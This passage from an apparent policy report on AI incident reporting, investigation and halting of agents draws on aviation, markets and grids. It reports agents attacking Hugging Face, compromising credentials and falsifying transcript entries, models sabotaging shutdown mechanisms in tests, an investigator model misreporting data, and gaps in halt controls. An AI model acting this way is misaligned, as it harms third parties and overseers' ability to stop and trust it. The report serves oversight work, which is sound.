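The AI Incident Reporting Act would go much further in protecting companies. Nobody could use a developer's report as evidence against it in a civil or criminal case, and no federal, state or local agency could use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. The Act makes exceptions for enforcing the reporting duty and for preventing risks to national security or public safety. The protection would cover the report and anything the developer created solely to prepare it. Courts could still obtain the developer's ordinary logs, and victims could still sue, but they would have to prove their case from other evidence. A developer that failed to report could face a penalty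 of up to $2 million, and each further day would count as a separate offence.

The ban on using reports to regulate is the bill's weakest point. If a developer reported that its agents regularly misread other firms' order confirmations, the public safety exception might not apply, because the losses are commercial. An agency would then have to discover the fault some other way before it could require a correction. Aviation's narrower rule is better. The FAA can use NASA's anonymous reports to change procedures, but it cannot use a report to punish the pilot who filed it.

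Critics of safe harbours worry that a company could report a failure and then treat the matter as closed. The ten delivery firms would want their €60,000 back, and the developer's account might be the only document that explained the cascade. If a safe harbour kept that account out of court, the firms would have to pay an expert to interpret thousands of pages of logs. But without protection, the developer's lawyers might cut the account to two guarded paragraphs, which would help neither the firms nor the oversight body.

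A workable compromise would separate punishment from compensation. The body could promise not to penalise inadvertent failures that a company reports fully and on time, and withdraw the promise if the company concealed anything. Victims could still claim compensation and could obtain the logs and a neutral timeline, but not the company's own analysis of its mistakes. Employees who report in good faith should have stronger protection than their employers, because speaking up is riskier for them and they benefit less from a cover-up. GovAI's suggestion to test such safe harbours before adopting them widely is wise, because nobody yet knows how much more AI companies would disclose in return.

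The EU's code of practice offers weaker protection. It states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this does not stop the Commission or a court from using the report. OpenAI filed its reports anyway, but journalists and investigators were already examining its agents, so its case is a poor test of how other companies would behave.

### What to publish

People who submit reports will lose interest if the system publishes nothing. Pilots can search NASA's database and read a monthly bulletin based on their reports. AI developers and deployers currently get much less back. California's SB 53 exempts companies' reports from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027. According to GovAI, the EU does not require developers to share lessons routinely with one another.

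The public cannot get a reliable count of incidents. TechRadar's article, written by an executive, reports that four leading developers disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, and estimates the true number at more than 80. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. Both companies had already made disclosures, so the Commission evidently did not think these gave it a full picture.

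Anonymity is harder to achieve in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, but only a handful of companies could have started tens of thousands of agents in a single test. Removing OpenAI's name from a report on the Hugging Face attack would fool nobody. For well-known developers, the body may have to choose between naming the company and leaving out the details that make the report useful. It should name the company when the incident harmed outsiders, who will probably talk about it anyway. (The next section covers the investigations that would follow such cases.)

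The problem is easier for most deployers, because many use similar agents and the useful lesson rarely depends on which firm was involved. Within a few days of the café manager's report, the body could warn all buyers and sellers that agents use "accepted" to mean different things. A wholesaler that read the warning could change its agent's reply the same day.

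## Investigating an incident that involves many agents

The wholesaler could change its agent's reply without learning why nobody had noticed the mismatch for a whole night. Finding that out would take an investigation, which would hardly be justified for a few sacks of coffee but would be for an incident that injured people or spread through hundreds of companies. The NTSB has one of the best-developed procedures for such investigations. The nearest equivalent for a large group of AI agents is METR and Redwood Research's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, published in August 2026.

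### Preserving the evidence

An airline must notify the NTSB immediately after an accident. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), it must also preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and its records about the aircraft and crew until the board takes custody of them or releases them. Until then, people may move wreckage only to free someone, prevent further damage or protect the public, and should sketch or photograph its position if they can. The airline must keep its internal memos about the accident too. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who knowingly hides part of a crashed aircraft faces up to 10 years in prison.

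After a major accident, the NTSB sends a team of specialists, who usually stay four to ten days, according to its *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024). They work in groups on subjects such as engines, weather and maintenance records, under one investigator-in-charge. They can enter property, copy records, question anyone with relevant knowledge and subpoena evidence, including personal phones. The board alone decides when and how to test the evidence, so a manufacturer cannot take a broken part back to its own laboratory first.

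After an incident involving AI agents, investigators may want to run the agents again as well as read the logs. For this they need the exact version of the model, its instructions, its stored memory and the tools it used. Much of this disappears in ordinary use, because deployers restart agents, developers replace models and many logging systems delete old entries automatically. The rule about moving wreckage would also work well for AI agents. A company could stop its agents to prevent harm, but it should save a copy of their state first if there is time.

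An AI board should send preservation orders to every firm in the chain on the same day, before anyone knows where the fault lies. It could use a central index of transactions to find those firms.

### Companies as parties to the inquiry

The NTSB completed 1,436 investigative reports in 2025, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. In September of that year it had 416 employees, according to the NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission*. It copes partly by borrowing experts from the organisations involved in an accident, which it calls parties. After an airline crash these usually include the airline, the makers of the aircraft and its engines, and the unions. Only the FAA has a right to be a party, and the board chooses the rest for their technical knowledge. (Foreign governments take part under separate rules, which a later section covers.)

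The parties' experts join the groups, but an NTSB employee chairs each one. According to guidance that comes with the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, the agreement these experts sign, each group records its findings in field notes, which all its members sign. Anyone who disagrees with an entry writes the objection beside it. The chair then turns the notes into a factual report.

According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the parties check that report for accuracy before the board publishes it, but they take no part in the analysis. NTSB staff do the analysis and draft the final report, and the board's members vote on it. A party can submit its own view of the cause, which the board also publishes.

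This system gives the board access to engineers who know the product better than its own staff do. It also lets a company learn about a dangerous fault early and correct it. In 2025 the NTSB recorded 356 safety improvements made without a formal recommendation.

The main criticism is that parties with a stake in the outcome help to establish the facts. The same companies often become defendants in lawsuits over the accident. A manufacturer's engineer might propose only tests that are likely to clear the product, or fail to mention an awkward document. After a Boeing 747 exploded near New York in 1996, Boeing took until 1999 to give the NTSB its own 1980 study of overheated fuel tanks in a military version of the aircraft. RAND's *Safety in the Skies*, a review of the board's methods, called for a stronger party process.

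The board has several safeguards against this:

- Parties must promise not to withhold any relevant information, and must hand over the findings of their own internal reviews.
- They cannot send lawyers or anyone who represents insurers or claimants. Where possible, they should not send anyone who was directly involved in the accident.
- They cannot discuss the investigation's findings in public before the board does.
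- The board can suspend or remove a party that breaks the rules.

In June 2024 the US National Transportation Safety Board penalised Boeing for giving journalists unreleased details about an Alaska Airlines jet that had lost a door plug in flight. Boeing remained a party to the inquiry but lost access to the inquiry's information.

Rivalry between the parties may do more than any of these rules to keep an investigation accurate. An airline, a manufacturer and a pilots' union each want to avoid blame, so they check one another's claims. The café chain, the wholesaler and the payment company would probably do the same. But two retailers whose pricing agents had learned to keep prices high would both benefit from the same innocent explanation, so neither would correct the other. The oversight body would then need its own economists and price data from a source other than the retailers. It should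 also keep each retailer's confidential information from the other, although the NTSB sometimes shares such information between parties.

### Probable cause, and why courts cannot use it

The board's final report names one or more probable causes and usually some contributing factors. In the Alaska Airlines case, the NTSB found that four bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. It identified the cause as Boeing's failure to adequately train, guide and oversee its factory workers, and listed weak enforcement by the FAA as a contributing factor. An investigation normally takes 12 to 24 months to reach this stage, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*.

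The board does not decide who is legally liable, and the U.S. Code bars people from using any part of its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. This gives companies less reason to dispute the report's wording, and lets the board give its opinion of the cause without deciding a court case. The bar does not cover the investigators' factual reports, according to eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions*, so victims' lawyers can use the measurements and records and hire their own experts to explain them. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which the judge excluded a board report and the parts of an expert's statement that drew on it.

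An AI law could divide investigation reports in the same way, but the line between fact and analysis would be harder to draw. "The selling agent took a unit to mean a sack" is the central fact of the wholesaler's mistaken sale, but it is also an interpretation of how a model behaved. The law could treat such a statement as fact if the logs or a repeat test support it, and keep the board's opinion about why the firms had not prevented the mistake out of court. Regulators could still act on the whole report, because the American restriction applies only to damages suits.

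### What happens to recommendations

The NTSB's recommendations are not binding, because a board that could enforce them would end up judging its own rules. The board also does not have to weigh the costs of its recommendations, whereas the FAA, like other federal agencies, must compare costs with benefits before it imposes an expensive rule.

Recipients have nevertheless carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the NTSB has closed since 1967. This figure excludes open recommendations, and closing one usually takes several years, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.

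The record with individual regulators can be worse. In *Up in the Air*, Featherston, Sterman and colleagues analysed 25 years of NTSB recommendations to the FAA. Nearly a quarter had ended with a response that the NTSB called unacceptable, or with a replacement recommendation after another crash. Of the 187 still open, 15 had been open for more than ten years. For 90 of the recommendations where the NTSB was dissatisfied, the correspondence included the word "cost". *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) describes an analysis that found the US railway regulator had acted on only five of 81 recommendations.

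Early, simple recommendations seem more likely to be acted on. Less than six weeks after the collision near Washington in January 2025, the board issued two urgent recommendations about helicopter routes, and the transportation secretary acted on them at once. Its final report, a year after the crash, made 50 recommendations. Six months later the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the country was no closer to addressing many of the safety gaps, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026). An AI board should therefore issue its most important recommendations during the inquiry.

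### The inquiry at OpenAI

METR published a proposal for how to investigate AI incidents in late July 2026, soon after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It called on companies to log every such incident and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

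Investigators would first establish what the agents had done and why, then look for the origins of the behaviour in the agents' training. They would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. To go deeper, researchers could remove part of the training data and test whether the behaviour changed. METR thought a full investigation might take weeks or months, and a narrower one could provide the basic facts sooner.

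What OpenAI agreed to on 29 July was the narrower kind. It covered seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in use or only in testing?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What were the main steps in the attack?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and if so, how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to what they did?

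OpenAI had asked for the seventh. The agreement did not cover how the agents had acquired this behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether the company's own investigation was sound. OpenAI also chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' message boards in May and the later days when they were still active inside OpenAI's systems. METR therefore did not examine why OpenAI's staff had missed the early warnings, which may be the most useful lesson for other companies.

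Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke at length with nine of its researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits to analyse the data. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the unreleased model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either.

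OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. METR said that, apart from the cases it pointed out, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admitted, as it had in its earlier report on four AI companies, that the need for good relations with developers had influenced some of its decisions, although it stands by its findings. The NTSB has less need for good relations with airlines because they cannot refuse its future inquiries.

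### Tracing 100 messages

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, each recording the actions and written reasoning of one agent. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the attack, so the investigators did not know how much was missing.

They found out by checking the transcripts against a copy of the agents' main message board. During their second visit, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. If the transcripts were complete, every message should have appeared in one of them. Of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, the investigators could trace only three. OpenAI searched again and found six. It then repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity.

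For the third visit OpenAI supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. METR took a new sample of 100 messages, with these results:

| What the search found | Messages |
|---|---|
| The agent and the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| The probable agent, but not the action | 6 |
| Neither | 1 |

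METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Many of the transcripts had gaps, so METR estimated that they recorded a little over 90% of the board's activity.

With 93 successes in a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly lie between 86% and 97%. This is still precise enough to show that the final set was far better than the earlier one. The method can only reveal missing agents that posted on the main board, but METR inferred from other searches that agents had probably used other channels for only a small part of their communication. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified.

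An oversight body could use the same method whenever two records overlap. For example, it could take 100 sales from the wholesaler's records and look for the matching orders in the café chain's logs. The check is strongest when different companies hold the two records. In METR's case, OpenAI had supplied both.

### AI as the investigator's assistant

No team could have read all the transcripts. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Even if each contained only two million, one person reading full time at 250 words a minute would need about 65 years to finish all 1,300.

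The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to check thoroughly. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR also found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, Sol did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively.

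METR's investigators relied on Sol to read the evidence, even though about 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on the same model. They noticed no deliberate lies in Sol's analysis but were not confident that they would have detected one.

The NTSB is introducing AI more cautiously. Its staff must declare when they have used it, and specialists check every transcript AI makes of a recording, according to Aviation International News' *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026). Checking every transcript is practical when a recording lasts a few hours. For a case with 1,300 long transcripts, investigators could instead use models from a developer not involved in the incident to read them, and check a small random sample themselves.

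### Finding causes when every agent followed its rules

Investigators already deal with accidents in which several organisations each held part of the explanation. In March 2023 a gas explosion at a sweet factory in West Reading, Pennsylvania, killed seven people. The gas had leaked from an old plastic fitting on an underground pipe. Heat from the factory's own steam pipe, which had cracked nearby, had weakened the fitting. The factory did not know that its steam pipe had corroded, and the gas company's safety checks took no account of the heat because the company did not know the steam pipe was there.

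The NTSB named the decay of the fitting as the probable cause and listed the other conditions as contributing factors. It sent recommendations to both companies, several regulators and industry bodies, and all 50 states. An investigator can apply similar reasoning to incidents involving agents.

Suppose a clinic's purchasing agent orders $30,000 worth of vaccine, which has to stay cold. The distributor's agent sells it and books a courier, whose own agent plans the deliveries. The vaccine spends the weekend in a warm depot and spoils, although every agent has followed its instructions. The investigator starts by combining the three firms' logs into one timeline:

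| Time | Firm | What its agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 13:00 | Clinic | Ordered the vaccine for delivery "by end of day" |
| Friday, 13:30 | Distributor | Had it packed in a box that stays cold for 24 hours, and wrote "keep cold" in the courier's notes field |
| Friday, 15:10 | Courier | Moved the delivery from 16:00 to 20:00 to save a trip |
| Friday, 15:11 | Distributor | Accepted the new time without asking the clinic |
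| Friday, 20:00 | Courier | Learned that the clinic had closed at 18:00, and sent the box to an unrefrigerated depot |
| Monday, 09:00 | Courier | Had the spoiled vaccine delivered |

She then asks, for each firm, what change would have prevented the loss:

| Possible change | Would it have saved the vaccine? |
|---|---|
| The clinic's agent states the closing time in its order | Yes, if the courier's agent had planned around it |
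| The distributor's agent asks the clinic about the new time | Probably, because staff were there until 18:00 |
| The distributor uses a box that stays cold for 72 hours | Yes, because only 67.5 hours passed before delivery |
| The courier's agent acts on the "keep cold" note | Yes, if a refrigerated depot had space |
| The courier's agent rings the clinic at 19:30 | No, because the clinic had already closed |

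Any one of four changes, spread across the three firms, would probably have prevented the spoilage, so blaming one firm would be arbitrary. The report could state that the vaccine spoiled because it spent longer in a warm depot than its box could keep it cold. It would then list four contributing factors: an order without a closing time, a new delivery time that nobody checked with the clinic, a box suited only to next-day delivery, and planning software that ignored handling notes.

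The best recommendation might be for whoever designs the message format for such orders, even though they were not involved in the incident. They could add required fields for closing time and storage temperature, which would protect every clinic that uses the format.

Testing one change at a time can fail when two faults would each have caused the harm on its own. Suppose the distributor had also packed vaccine that was already out of date. Better delivery would not have made it usable, and a fresh batch would still have spoiled in the depot. Since no single change would have prevented the loss, a careless investigator might conclude that neither fault mattered. An investigator has to test changes in combination, starting with those that the timeline connects.

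When a large group of agents causes an incident, it is more useful to ask about the conditions they shared than about any one agent. Removing any one of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would probably have made little difference. METR pointed to the impossible exercises and to a shared software system through which the agents noticed one another. Changing either might have prevented the attack.

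Unlike crash investigators, AI investigators may be able to run the event again. If the three firms had preserved their agents, the investigator could replay Friday's order 100 times unchanged and 100 times with the closing time included. If the vaccine spoiled in 80 of the unchanged replays and 5 of the others, she would have good evidence that the missing closing time mattered. The agents might behave differently if they recognised the replay as a test, so she should compare the unchanged replays with Friday's logs. METR could not replay the Hugging Face attack because it had no access to the main model.

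### What a statutory inquiry could have added

A board with the NTSB's powers could have investigated the attack on very different terms:

| | The inquiry at OpenAI | An inquiry with the NTSB's powers |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to start it | OpenAI | The board |
| Scope | Seven questions and a fixed period | Whatever the board considers relevant |
| Evidence | What OpenAI supplied on request | Subpoenas to every company involved |
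| The main model | Unavailable | The board could require access for testing |
| Confidential information | OpenAI could redact it | The board could publish what a key finding needed, after 10 days' notice |
| Time to the report | Four weeks from the agreement | Usually 12 to 24 months |

The power to bring other companies into the investigation might have mattered most. METR worked mainly from OpenAI's records, but a board could have made Hugging Face a party and combined its 17,000 recorded events with the agents' transcripts. It could also have approached the operators of four other platforms where, according to The Decoder, the agents had compromised credentials. Senator Markey's proposed board would have this kind of power through subpoenas.

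The voluntary inquiry was much faster than a full NTSB investigation. METR published the report on 26 August, just over six weeks after the attack ended, while other companies were still running similar tests.

OpenAI was also fairly open with the investigators. It gave them the agents' unedited reasoning, invited them back twice, and confirmed with its own larger sample that its earlier transcripts had covered only about 30% of the activity. Under a subpoena, its researchers might have been less willing to speculate about what had gone wrong. But a company under less public scrutiny might not have invited outside investigators at all.

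A statutory board could keep some of these advantages by hiring outside evaluators in the first week. It could use its subpoena power only if a company refused to cooperate or wanted to leave out an awkward question, such as why OpenAI's staff had let the test continue.

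## Halting agents and allowing them to restart

If OpenAI had halted its test at the first warnings, it could have investigated before any agent attacked Hugging Face. But stopping agents can itself cause damage, and some of their work may continue elsewhere. Someone also has to judge when it is safe to restart them. Stock exchanges, aviation regulators and grid operators have faced these problems for decades, with mixed results.

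### Trading halts

US stock exchanges adopted market-wide trading halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. The current rules depend on how far the S&P 500 share index has fallen since the previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | Effect |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is already 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, with the same exception |
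| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Such a halt gives traders time to check the news, switch off faulty programs and find money to buy with, though it repairs nothing itself. The rules fix its length in advance, so nobody has to decide during a panic when to reopen. A very short pause can be enough. In the Flash Crash, futures prices stopped falling after trading paused for five seconds.

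Individual shares have price bands. For most of the day, a large company's shares cannot trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for at least five minutes. The exchange that lists the share then holds an auction to set the reopening price.

*US Equity Market Structure* (Novick, De Jesus and colleagues, 2015), a paper from the asset manager BlackRock, describes 24 August 2015 as the first real test of the halts adopted after the Flash Crash. Investors were worried about China's economy. The most heavily traded share fund had dropped more than 5% before the market opened, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). When trading began, safeguards against a catastrophic fall kept many shares on the New York Stock Exchange from opening,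 including nearly half of the shares held by exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share.

Professional traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket. That morning they could not value the baskets, so many stopped buying or offered very low prices. Fund prices plunged and hit their bands, and each pause removed another price that traders used to value other funds. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 halts. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each.

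The market-wide halt, which relied on the S&P 500 index, never took effect. The largest fund that tracks the index fell by almost 8%, but the index itself fell by only about 5%, partly because it still used Friday's closing prices for shares whose opening had been delayed.

The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that the SEC found opening procedures and trading rules had made the disorder worse. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) reports that exchanges had also responded inconsistently. They later agreed to let the listing exchange reopen a share first. This is an argument for coordinating halts rather than abandoning them, since about 80% of exchange-traded products had no halt that day.

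The same thing could happen among agents. If a marketplace suspends the wholesaler's selling agent, buying agents may treat this as a coffee shortage and rush to other sellers, raising prices and triggering more suspensions. The marketplace should therefore announce a halt in a form that agents can read, with the time of the next update.

### From grounding to return: the Boeing 737 MAX

A trading halt ends after a set time, but the grounding of the 737 MAX had no end date because the aircraft had a fault that had to be repaired first.

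The second crash, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and European regulators did the same on 12 March. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, after satellite data and wreckage suggested a link with the first crash. The FAA had only preliminary evidence and had not established the cause. Its order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

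The suspect software pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing rewrote the software to compare two sensors, to act only once per event and never to overpower the pilots. The grounding also gave engineers time to find a separate weakness in the flight computer that neither crash had exposed. A simulator test revealed it in June 2019, and fixing it required another software change.

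The FAA tested the changes with its own engineers and pilots and required new simulator training. It lifted the order in November 2020, after 20 months, but no aircraft could carry passengers until its operator had installed the new software, changed the wiring, run a sensor test and made a trial flight. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that the return did not depend on a date or on the end of the accident investigation. Ethiopia did not publish its final report until December 2022.

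A regulator may not need to know what caused a failure before it allows a system to restart. In January 2013 the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery failures. It allowed flights again about three months later, although investigators still did not know why the batteries had overheated. By then Boeing had redesigned the battery and enclosed it in a steel box that would contain a fire and vent the smoke outside.

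The choice between repair and containment matters for agents because explaining their behaviour may take months. The café chain could restart its buying agent with a limit of one coffee order a day before anyone had explained the nine orders. That would be a reasonable condition for a known kind of harm, but a poor one for agents that had already found a way around their limits.

### Cutting part of a grid to save the rest

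Electricity supply and demand have to match at every moment. When demand exceeds supply, the grid's frequency falls, and if it falls far enough, power stations disconnect to protect their equipment. That deepens the shortage and can bring down the whole grid. In North America, organisations called reliability coordinators monitor the grid across large regions and can order local operators to cut off some customers before this happens. The operators must comply unless doing so would be unsafe, damage equipment or break the law.

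On 14 August 2003 a blackout spread from Ohio across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, affecting about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand. A joint US-Canadian inquiry concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts of load (about a fortieth of the eventual loss) around Cleveland and Akron early enough would have prevented the blackout.

Things can also go wrong when operators do act, as they did in Texas in February 2021. Extreme cold disabled many of the state's power stations, and the grid's frequency fell so low that more would have disconnected within minutes. The state's grid operator ordered cuts that reached 20,000 megawatts, which saved the grid. However, the owners of some gas facilities that supplied the power stations had not registered them as critical, so the cuts hit those facilities too and reduced the electricity supply further. Local companies had planned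 to rotate the outages, but many homes had no power for days, and people died of cold.

A marketplace could similarly slow or suspend some of its agents instead of stopping them all. If order messages overwhelmed it, it might limit each agent to one order a minute, or suspend agents that restock shops while those that order hospital medicines kept running. Before an emergency, it would need a list of essential agents and the agents and services they depend on. Deployers would have to update the list, and some would exaggerate how essential their agents are.

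### Where a halt can act

Even a company that wants to stop its own agent may not control all of it. No single organisation controls the whole AI supply chain, as Reed and colleagues note, and each can shut off only its own part.

| Where the halt acts | Who usually controls it | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | The model's developer | New decisions by agents that use the model | Actions already requested, and agents that switch to another model |
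| Hosting | The deployer or a cloud company | The program that runs the agent | Copies on other servers |
| Credentials | The deployer, or the service that issued them | New use of accounts and services | Jobs that a service has already accepted |
| Tool gateway | The deployer or marketplace | Orders, emails and database changes that pass through it | Actions that take another route |
| Payments | A bank or payment company | Transfers that have not settled | Anything that does not need money |

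Perez adds the processors and the power supply as places to intervene. Cutting the power is the crudest option, because it may corrupt the logs that investigators need and cannot reverse anything the agent has already done elsewhere. The attack on Hugging Face revealed another place, the shared software store through which OpenAI's agents exchanged messages. For many interaction incidents, blocking the link between agents may do less harm than stopping the agents. The marketplace could have ended the café chain's loop by blocking messages between the two agents, leaving both free to deal with other companies.

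A halt can only be as narrow as the available controls allow. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The controls also have to work without the agent's help. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Telling them to allow the shutdown did not reliably prevent this. These tests were artificial, and the rate was about 16% in a benchmark of more realistic situations. Other agents comply too easily. One shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match its owner's. A halt should therefore act through software that the agent cannot alter and that verifies who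 sent the order.

### How often anything stops a harmful AI system

Perez also studied what had stopped AI systems in practice. He had two language models from rival companies independently code about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He then excluded incidents in which AI was only incidental, which left 1,213.

In 972 of the incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system during the incident. For example, a security robot that knocked into a child at a shopping mall continued its patrol. Product withdrawals after the harm was complete did not count as stops. Automatic cut-offs inside the system accounted for 32 of the 241 stops, and most of the others came from companies, regulators and courts.

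In 340 of the 972 cases, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but nobody had put one in place. Of these, 506 lacked the legal authority for a stop and 126 lacked the technical capacity. For agentic systems, technical capacity was missing more often than legal authority, in 30 cases compared with five.

That reversal rests on little evidence about agents that trade or write software. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and only six involved software agents. The database also contains only reported incidents, so a halt that prevented harm is less likely to appear in it.

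The coding was also uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%, before Perez resolved their disagreements. He re-examined 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five. His figure for missing legal authority depends heavily on a decision to count deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, even though reliable technical screening did not exist either.

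The study offers better evidence that reported harms usually continue until they end on their own than it does about why. Even so, an oversight body should not assume that the power to order halts will be enough. It could require deployers to stop a sample of agents in a yearly drill and measure how long the agents' activity takes to end.

### Why work continues after an agent stops

Suppose the café chain stops its buying agent at 5 p.m. By then the agent has asked a second agent to look for cheaper milk, scheduled a bread order for 6 a.m. and sent the wholesaler a coffee order that is waiting in a queue. The chain may still receive all three products even though the buying agent has stopped.

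Ordinary controls do not reliably stop an agent from acting. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used open-source toolkits for building agents. Their approval, cancellation and time-limit controls appear to guarantee that an agent will take no further outside action, but none of the six fully achieved this. Five could pause an agent until a person approved an action, but in all five the pause held up one branch of the agent's work while a parallel branch continued. An agent could therefore pay for one order while a manager was still deciding whether to approve another.

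When Khan ran real models on these toolkits, actions ran despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the fault mostly did not appear. Khan also built a gate outside the toolkit that every action has to pass. It blocked every failure found in the tests and added about a thousandth of a second to each action, but it cannot stop an action that can bypass it.

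Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes an even more awkward case, in which stopping an agent sets off new activity. For example, a program might start a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Lu writes about test environments, but deployed agents can create the same problem. The remedy is to record everything that each agent starts, schedules or delegates. A shutdown controller can then disable the waiting program before stopping the agent, cancel the agent's other jobs and withdraw their access. If the records are incomplete, the controller may also have to interrupt unrelated work.

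Withdrawing credentials is faster than tracking down each job. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a scheme in which revoking an agent's authority also invalidates the credentials of every sub-agent that received its authority from that agent. But this may not be enough, as Zhu and Wang (2026) show in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. Once the wholesaler's queue has accepted the coffee order, it may never check the buying agent's credential again.

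Zhu and Wang also explain why asking each company whether its agents have stopped can give the wrong answer. The café chain may truthfully report that it has no outgoing messages just before it sends an order, and the wholesaler may truthfully report that it has received nothing while the order is still on its way. To rule this out, a checker has to match every message sent with one that the recipient accepted, rejected or let expire. Shared references such as M-31 would make this possible.

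The method gives one of three verdicts: stopped, still active or indeterminate. A company's silence counts as indeterminate, however long it lasts. If a foreign hosting company reveals nothing about its job queues and cannot block them, an outside check cannot distinguish an idle system from one with a job scheduled for later. An oversight body should report such a halt as unconfirmed and warn any companies that a pending job might affect.

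Some agents work for several customers. Stopping a shared delivery agent because of one customer's faulty orders would delay the other customers' parcels. Zhu and Wang would let the agent continue only with work that has a separate, valid authorisation.

### A safe state for a half-finished task

A system can still be dangerous after it has completely stopped. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set seven hand brakes and left a locomotive running to supply the air brakes. Canadian investigators later calculated that the train needed at least 17 hand brakes to hold without air. The engineer had tested the hand brakes while some of the air brakes were still on, so the test could not show whether they would hold the train alone.

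That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters followed the railway's instructions and shut off its fuel and electrical circuits, which cut the air supply to the brakes that were keeping the parked train in place. The air slowly leaked out, and just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people. As Perez notes, regulators responded with stricter rules for securing parked trains.

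The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt in a "safe state" but does not define the term. The Lac-Mégantic rail disaster suggests defining it as a state in which a task can be left unattended for as long as the halt may last without doing serious harm. The steps needed to reach that state depend on how far the task has progressed.

| When the halt arrives | Safer way to leave the task |
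|---|---|
| The agent has drafted an order but not sent it | Keep the draft and block sending |
| The seller has the order but has not shipped the goods | Ask the seller to hold it |
| The buyer has paid, but the seller has not confirmed | Freeze the payment if possible, and have a person call the seller |
| The agent has changed half the prices in a catalogue | Restore the old prices or finish the update |
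| A courier is carrying vaccine that must stay cold | Finish the delivery, or take it to a refrigerated depot |

Stopping at once would be the wrong choice for the vaccine and probably for the catalogue. Deployers therefore need to decide in advance which tasks an agent may finish, and who will finish them if the agent cannot. *Law at the Speed of AI* recommends narrowing an agent's authority where a full stop would cause significant loss. The deployer could let the courier's agent complete deliveries under way but not accept new ones. If a service has to keep running, Lu proposes that a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops.

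Perez proposes making more tasks reversible, for example by holding certain transfers before they settle and keeping deleted files recoverable. Delays would annoy customers and could do harm in an emergency, so he would limit them to actions that could do enough harm to justify the wait. Perez also argues that hospitals, banks and utilities should be able to provide a minimum service while their AI systems are off.

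### When the evidence justifies a halt

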